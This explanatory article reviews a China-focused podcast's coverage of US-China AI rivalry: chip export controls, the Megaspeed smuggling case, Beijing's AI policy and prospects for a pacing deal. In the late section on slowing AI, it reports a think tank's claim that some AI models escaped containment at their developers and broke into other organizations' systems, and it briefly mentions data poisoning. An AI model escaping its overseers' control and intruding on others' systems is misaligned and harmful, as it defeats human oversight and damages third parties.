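A month later the hosts discussed the MATCH Act, a bill meant to align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with America's. The bill is in the title of the April 23 episode, Sinocism's *Xi Wants the Strait of Hormuz Reopened*, but both hosts' opinions of it are unclear. Thompson's February 2025 plan also called for tighter equipment controls, so someone could support a bill like this and still want to sell China finished chips.

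Renting chips is a simpler way around the controls than smuggling them. A Chinese company can train a model in a data center in Malaysia, for example, without any chip entering China, and for years the rules mostly didn't restrict this. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. By Thompson's reasoning, the rule has a drawback that its supporters rarely consider, because rented Nvidia chips also come from Taiwan.

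### Megaspeed, Jensen Huang and Sharp's view

The smuggling question reached Nvidia's leadership through Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in late 2024 and later handed the case to the Justice Department. On October 29, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang, a senior Megaspeed executive, was passing information to Beijing. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, who isn't related to her, acknowledged an intimate relationship with her. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) recounts these reports and adds that Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers and that China's embassy called the allegations groundless smears.

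US authorities said that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after that, as Stanciuc reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). The later imports suggest that a manufacturer can't control where its chips go just by dropping a customer, though they don't prove that any chips reached China or that Nvidia supplied them directly.

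The podcast followed the story for weeks. According to Bishop's archive, the November 5 episode has a segment on "New Scrutiny for Nvidia" and is free in full. A week later, the hosts reacted to reports that the board was about to remove Huang. The board removed him the next morning.

Sharp published his own view that day in a column called "Jensen Huang Was Always Going to Lose." According to his summary, Huang had put "his own judgment" ahead of the US government's for four years, and his downfall was inevitable and "probably isn't over." Those four years cover the whole history of the controls, so Sharp's complaint was about much more than Megaspeed. He evidently thinks that a company should not set its own China policy when the government has one. That view doesn't imply that he thinks every rule was wise, or settle what he would say about a sale the government had approved, such as the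 H200's.

Thompson was more sympathetic. According to Stratechery's summaries, he wrote early in the affair that he hoped Huang would survive it, and later that corporate governance was a greater risk to Huang than national security. After the removal, he wrote that Huang probably wasn't coming back. Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, less than two weeks after the downfall Sharp had called "inevitable." Sharp was right, though, that the trouble wasn't over.

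House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." It was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

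He still denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules, and said he didn't believe Alice Huang was a spy. In early November, Nvidia said it had "thoroughly investigated and debunked" the diversion claims about Megaspeed a year before. By the hearing, it was investigating again, though it had found no proof of smuggling, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

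Senators from both parties wanted tougher enforcement. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were how Huang had spent years raising profits at the expense of national security and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). *Sharp China* released an episode on the day of the hearing, and Stratechery lists "Jensen Goes to Washington" as its third topic. The hosts often record on Wednesday evenings and the hearing was on a Thursday morning, so they may have recorded the episode before Huang testified.

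## How does the podcast explain China's AI policy and its rivalry with the United States?

Bishop usually starts from what China's leaders have published, often comparing a new official text with the last one of its kind. In *April Politburo meeting; Manus mess*, Bishop (2026) noticed that the Politburo had called for a deeper campaign against "involution," the Party's term for self-defeating competition, in its latest economic readout. It had not done so in the previous April's readout, so he expected a harsher crackdown. The Politburo also told officials to "fully implement" AI+, a plan to put AI to work across the economy, and listed computing networks alongside water and power grids as infrastructure to build.

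Bishop pays this much attention to wording because Chinese ministries and companies do too, and a clear signal from Xi can make them move quickly. But the texts are so long and vague that it is easy to find a prediction of almost any outcome in them afterwards. A better test of his method is a case where he committed to a prediction early, as he did in April 2025.

### "Bad news for Nvidia"

Several times a year, the Politburo holds a study session of about two hours on a subject that Xi considers a priority. ChinaTalk described the readout of the April 25, 2025 session as one of very few direct statements from Xi on AI. The session was the first on AI since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured, and Xi spoke afterwards. Outsiders have only the state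 media's summary of what Xi said.

Bishop translated the full summary in Sinocism. Xi conceded in it that China still had shortcomings in basic theory and core technologies. He told officials to concentrate resources on advanced chips and foundational software, and to build an "independent, controllable" system of AI hardware and software. He also wanted industry to adopt AI faster, with help from tax policy and government purchasing, and schools to teach it at every level. He called for new laws, monitoring and emergency plans to deal with AI's risks, and said AI could be an "international public good."

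Bishop thought the passage on chips was bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei. He read the last paragraph, which promised help to poorer countries, as a "smart response" to the Biden administration's plan to ration AI chips by country. More broadly, he concluded that the US and China had passed "the point of no return" in building separate AI systems, however far Washington relaxed its controls. The podcast expressed the same view that week. Its notes on Sinocism, which rarely state a conclusion about AI outright, say the session "spells bad news for Nvidia."

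Part of this was easy to predict. Washington had restricted the H20 earlier that month, which was already bad news for Nvidia and would have made any Chinese leader want domestic chips more. Bishop's claim that Beijing would keep pulling away from Nvidia even if Washington relented was riskier.

Washington relented in July, but Beijing discouraged purchases anyway. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had adapted to the US limits. Bishop (2025), in *Nvidia and China; EU and rare earth magnets; US-China*, wrote that if Xi had decided to block Nvidia's AI chips for good, the study session would look like an "obvious indicator." But he wasn't sure Xi had, because Beijing might be holding out for the B30, a cut-down version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip that was still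 many times more powerful than the H20. He would conclude that the market really was closed if Trump approved the B30 or the full Blackwell and Beijing still kept companies from buying in bulk.

Trump instead approved the H200, a generation older than Blackwell, and Beijing rationed it. By May 2026, ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* described China as refusing even the Nvidia exports that Washington had approved. Fudan University disputes that kind of account. It argues that Washington's conditions, such as sending the chips through the United States for testing, raised fears of tampering and delayed the deals. In its view, Americans who blame reluctant Chinese buyers are "mistaking effect for cause." Both explanations could be partly true, though the American conditions can't explain why Beijing wanted buyers to order domestic chips as well.

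Bishop got the direction right, and Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* made a similar judgment when the H20 sales resumed. But "point of no return" was probably too strong a description of 2025. Chinese laboratories were still training models on Nvidia chips overseas, so a separate Chinese system was still mostly a goal.

### What Beijing wants from AI

The Party needs private companies to build that system, but for several years it had treated them badly. Regulators stopped the share sale of Jack Ma's Ant Group in 2020 and then spent about two years disciplining the rest of the industry. In February 2025, Xi invited leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, to a symposium in Beijing. Thompson and Bishop discussed it that week in their crossover episode, and the episode notes Bishop posted call it a "rapprochement." In remarks to the Politburo two months later, Xi described an innovation system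 led by enterprises.

Self-reliance remained a theme of the show that spring. The notes Bishop posted in May 2025 include Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's comments on speeding it up.

Bishop gave his fullest public account of what China wants from AI in a February 2026 interview with TBPN. He said the government was less focused on reaching artificial general intelligence and building enormous models than on "diffusing" AI through society. He meant putting it into ordinary tasks and apps people already use, such as WeChat, which people in China use for messaging and much of daily life. He mentioned a boom in AI for medical advice, which Alibaba and other companies were pursuing. He said the models might not match ChatGPT or Gemini, but the approach was more practical.

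The hosts asked how ordinary Chinese people felt about losing jobs to AI. Bishop talked mostly about the government, which can press companies to keep more workers than they would on economic grounds alone. He didn't think the government had a good solution to youth unemployment, but neither that problem nor opposition to data centers was slowing its plans for AI. He said China could build as many data centers as it liked if it could get the chips.

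Bishop also said Beijing turned down the H20 but let in some H200s because only the H200 filled a real gap. China can make decent chips for running finished models, he said, but not the ones it needs for training.

Visitors to Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026 got a similar impression of China's priorities. Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) described the event as more like a sector-by-sector tour of the whole economy than an AI conference. But Beijing is not content with second place. Xi had told the Politburo that China needed breakthroughs in fundamental theory, and a government that cared only about everyday apps would not need the H200 for training. Five months after the interview, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Bishop's claim was about emphasis, and it fits the government better than the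 laboratories.

### What the state encouraged and what it stopped

On February 12, 2026, two days after that interview, Sharp and Bishop ended their show by discussing AI models as "propaganda vectors." Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values," so developers train their models to avoid or slant certain subjects. When a foreign company builds a product on one of these models, the slant may come with it, and users may not know where the model came from. The reading list in Sharp and Bishop's feed includes a China Media Project article on AI bias and a warning from Estonia's foreign intelligence service that Chinese AI "distorts perceptions." The notes mention only "the propaganda value of AI models," so it is hard to tell how serious the hosts thought the problem was.

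A month later the hosts opened with OpenClaw, a craze the government had not planned. OpenClaw is an open-source agent, a program that uses a language model to operate a person's computer and accounts. Its mascot is a lobster, and Chinese users called running it "raising a lobster." Giving an agent access to more files and passwords makes it both more useful and more dangerous. The notes for the March 12 episode list Beijing's response, security concerns and the question of who is liable when something goes wrong. They also include "why Tencent looks like a potential winner" once regulators have settled these issues. Tencent owns WeChat, so it already has many of the users and services an agent would need. Xi had called for both rapid adoption and safeguards in the same speech, but OpenClaw spread rapidly before the safeguards were in place.

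Beijing was much less accommodating about Manus, an AI agent company that began in China and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it in December 2025 for about $2 billion. The hosts first discussed a Chinese review of the deal in January. By their free episode of April 2, the authorities had reportedly barred both founders from leaving the country. The April 30 episode is titled "Beijing Kills Meta's Manus Deal."

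In the newsletter he published two days before that episode, Bishop was more sympathetic to Beijing than his position on chips might suggest. Reuters had reported that Meta spent only a few weeks on due diligence, and that neither company sought Chinese approval for the sale or for the move to Singapore. Bishop called this "remarkable" and thought it made the order to undo the deal "more justifiable." He also suspected that Meta had overpaid for a company with little technology of its own and might be glad to get out of the deal. But he thought the order hurt China by sending a "chilling message" to its own entrepreneurs and investors. Founders encouraged by Xi's symposium now knew that moving abroad might not be enough to let them sell to an American company.

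Money seems to have been less of a constraint than chips. The June 11 episode covered "A $295 Billion AI Buildout" and the Pentagon's allegation that Alibaba and other companies had links to the Chinese military. The public listing has only the title, so the hosts' opinion of the plan is unknown. But if Bishop was right in February that China could build all the data centers it wanted as long as it got the chips, the value of a program this size depends heavily on China's access to chips.

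In July, Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time and gave the keynote. Sinica Podcast called the speech his most extensive statement on AI so far. A World AI Cooperation Organization was also launched at the conference. The notes Bishop posted that month mention "questions about infrastructure in the Global South." A poor country can download a Chinese model for free, but it still needs data centers to run it, and China was short of chips itself. The notes also mention a "needle the U.S. could thread with open source policy," but don't describe it. Bishop had picked out the same offer to poorer countries from the Politburo readout 15 months earlier.

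In October, Beijing proposed export controls of its own. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that they would cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Technology that developers had already made public would be exempt. The hosts opened their October 21 episode with the proposal, according to Bishop's archive.

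In July, before the proposal, the research firm Trivium China discussed reports that the commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, about export controls. Trivium said the talks could change how Chinese companies release model weights, and that Beijing was trying to balance competitive models against security and control. Restricting AI exports is awkward for Beijing after it called AI an international public good. The exemption for published technology reduces the conflict, since Beijing can allow the release of most open models and still block a particularly valuable or dangerous one. Along with the Manus order, the proposal suggests that Beijing now believes it has AI worth keeping at home.

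### Three summits and a stalemate

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI was on the agenda each time. Before the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Sharp and Bishop released a free hour-long episode with "Modest Expectations" in its title. The episode notes on Sinocism list AI cooperation near the end, next to arms sales to Taiwan. The reading list includes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the two governments were looking for "guardrails" to keep their AI rivalry from turning into a crisis.

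After the first day, Sinocism's *Trump meets Xi; The new vision of building a constructive China-U.S. relationship* found that modest expectations had been about right, with few concrete results apart from a smaller-than-expected Boeing order. Bishop thought the most important news was the wording of the agreement to build a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability." The following week's podcast examined what Beijing meant by that phrase and why the Americans had adopted it. The notes Bishop posted suggest that "a calculated stalling tactic from both sides" might describe the situation better, though those words appear in quotation marks and may not be the hosts' own.

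In *US-China summit outcomes; Constructive relationship of strategic stability*, Bishop (2026) quoted the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Chinese think tank with close ties to the Ministry of State Security, as arguing that the contest had entered "a new phase of strategic stalemate." Mao used the same term in 1938 for the middle stage of the war against Japan, when Japan could advance no further and China gathered strength for a counteroffensive. In that sense, a stalemate is a period of preparation, which a Chinese strategist might welcome.

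The hosts used the term in the title of their free October 1 episode, "The Strategic Stalemate Era for the US and China," a few days after Xi's visit to Washington. Other observers had reached similar conclusions before the visit. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* argued that Chinese leaders think time is on their side and want to concede as little as possible to keep relations calm in the meantime. Browne (2026), in *The summit won't break the US-China stalemate*, thought the two sides disagreed on nearly everything despite their diplomacy.

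At the Washington meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for talking about AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House added that they had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability," according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI, but it does not describe them and is a weak source for such a large claim. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The American rule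 on overseas data centers took effect on the day of the meeting.

### Could the two governments agree to slow down?

The most ambitious proposal for these talks was a pacing deal, an agreement to limit how fast the most advanced AI progresses. The podcast discussed it on September 16, before the Washington summit, under the title "The Limited Potential for a Pacing Deal." The judgment in that title could be either host's, but it matches Bishop's advice in his newsletter a week earlier to keep expectations for AI talks low.

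The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States and China should try to reach an agreement to slow AI development. It pointed to models with unprecedented hacking abilities, including some that had escaped containment at the companies developing them and broken into other organizations' systems. It warned that future models could soon exceed people's ability to understand and control them, and that the damage would cross borders. Slowing down would give researchers and governments time to prepare. An agreement is supposed to overcome each country's reluctance to slow down alone.

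Supporters of talks can also argue that Beijing has changed. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that China has moved AI safety up its policy agenda as the technology has advanced. The two governments have also reached agreement on AI before, when they said in 2024 that a human, not an AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Skeptics cite the first official AI talks, held in Geneva that same year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. Carnegie favors rejecting any "chips for safety" trade, in which Washington would relax its controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. But that leaves American negotiators with less to offer for those promises.

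CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* doubts that Beijing would accept limits on its AI. Nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow made no progress until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both sides, who then signed two agreements within a year. China's leaders have had no similar scare over AI. CFR considers the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons sensible but a poor model for a pacing deal, because it did not constrain China's AI development.

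Verification would also be hard. Inspectors can count missiles, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data center, and the data center may not even be in China. The American lead makes it difficult to agree on terms as well. A ceiling near today's frontier would bind American companies first and let Chinese ones catch up, so the United States has a reason to reject it. China has a reason to reject a rule that slowed both countries equally, since that would preserve the American lead.

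China and the United States may not fear the same things. The September 16 episode also covered warnings about AI from the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Lan (2025), in *AI*, reported an earlier warning from the ministry about data poisoning, in which attackers tamper with a model's training data. In April 2026 the minister, Chen Yixin, named the technology contest between great powers as one of six kinds of threat to China, along with espionage and foreign-backed subversion, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). The ministry might therefore support strict controls on AI at home and still see an American proposal to slow down as part of that contest.

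The Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security," which makes this easy to miss. An American who proposes cooperation on AI safety may be thinking of a model that escapes human control, while a Chinese official who agrees may be thinking of one that helps people organize against the Party. In a free episode earlier that month, the hosts had discussed "political security as a paramount priority" for the Party, according to the notes Bishop posted.

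The hosts' low expectations for a pacing deal therefore look justified so far. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on about nine days after the episode is a much smaller step. It doesn't require either government to give up much or slow anyone's training runs, but it could be valuable if an AI system ever causes the kind of crisis that CFR thinks would have to come before a larger agreement.
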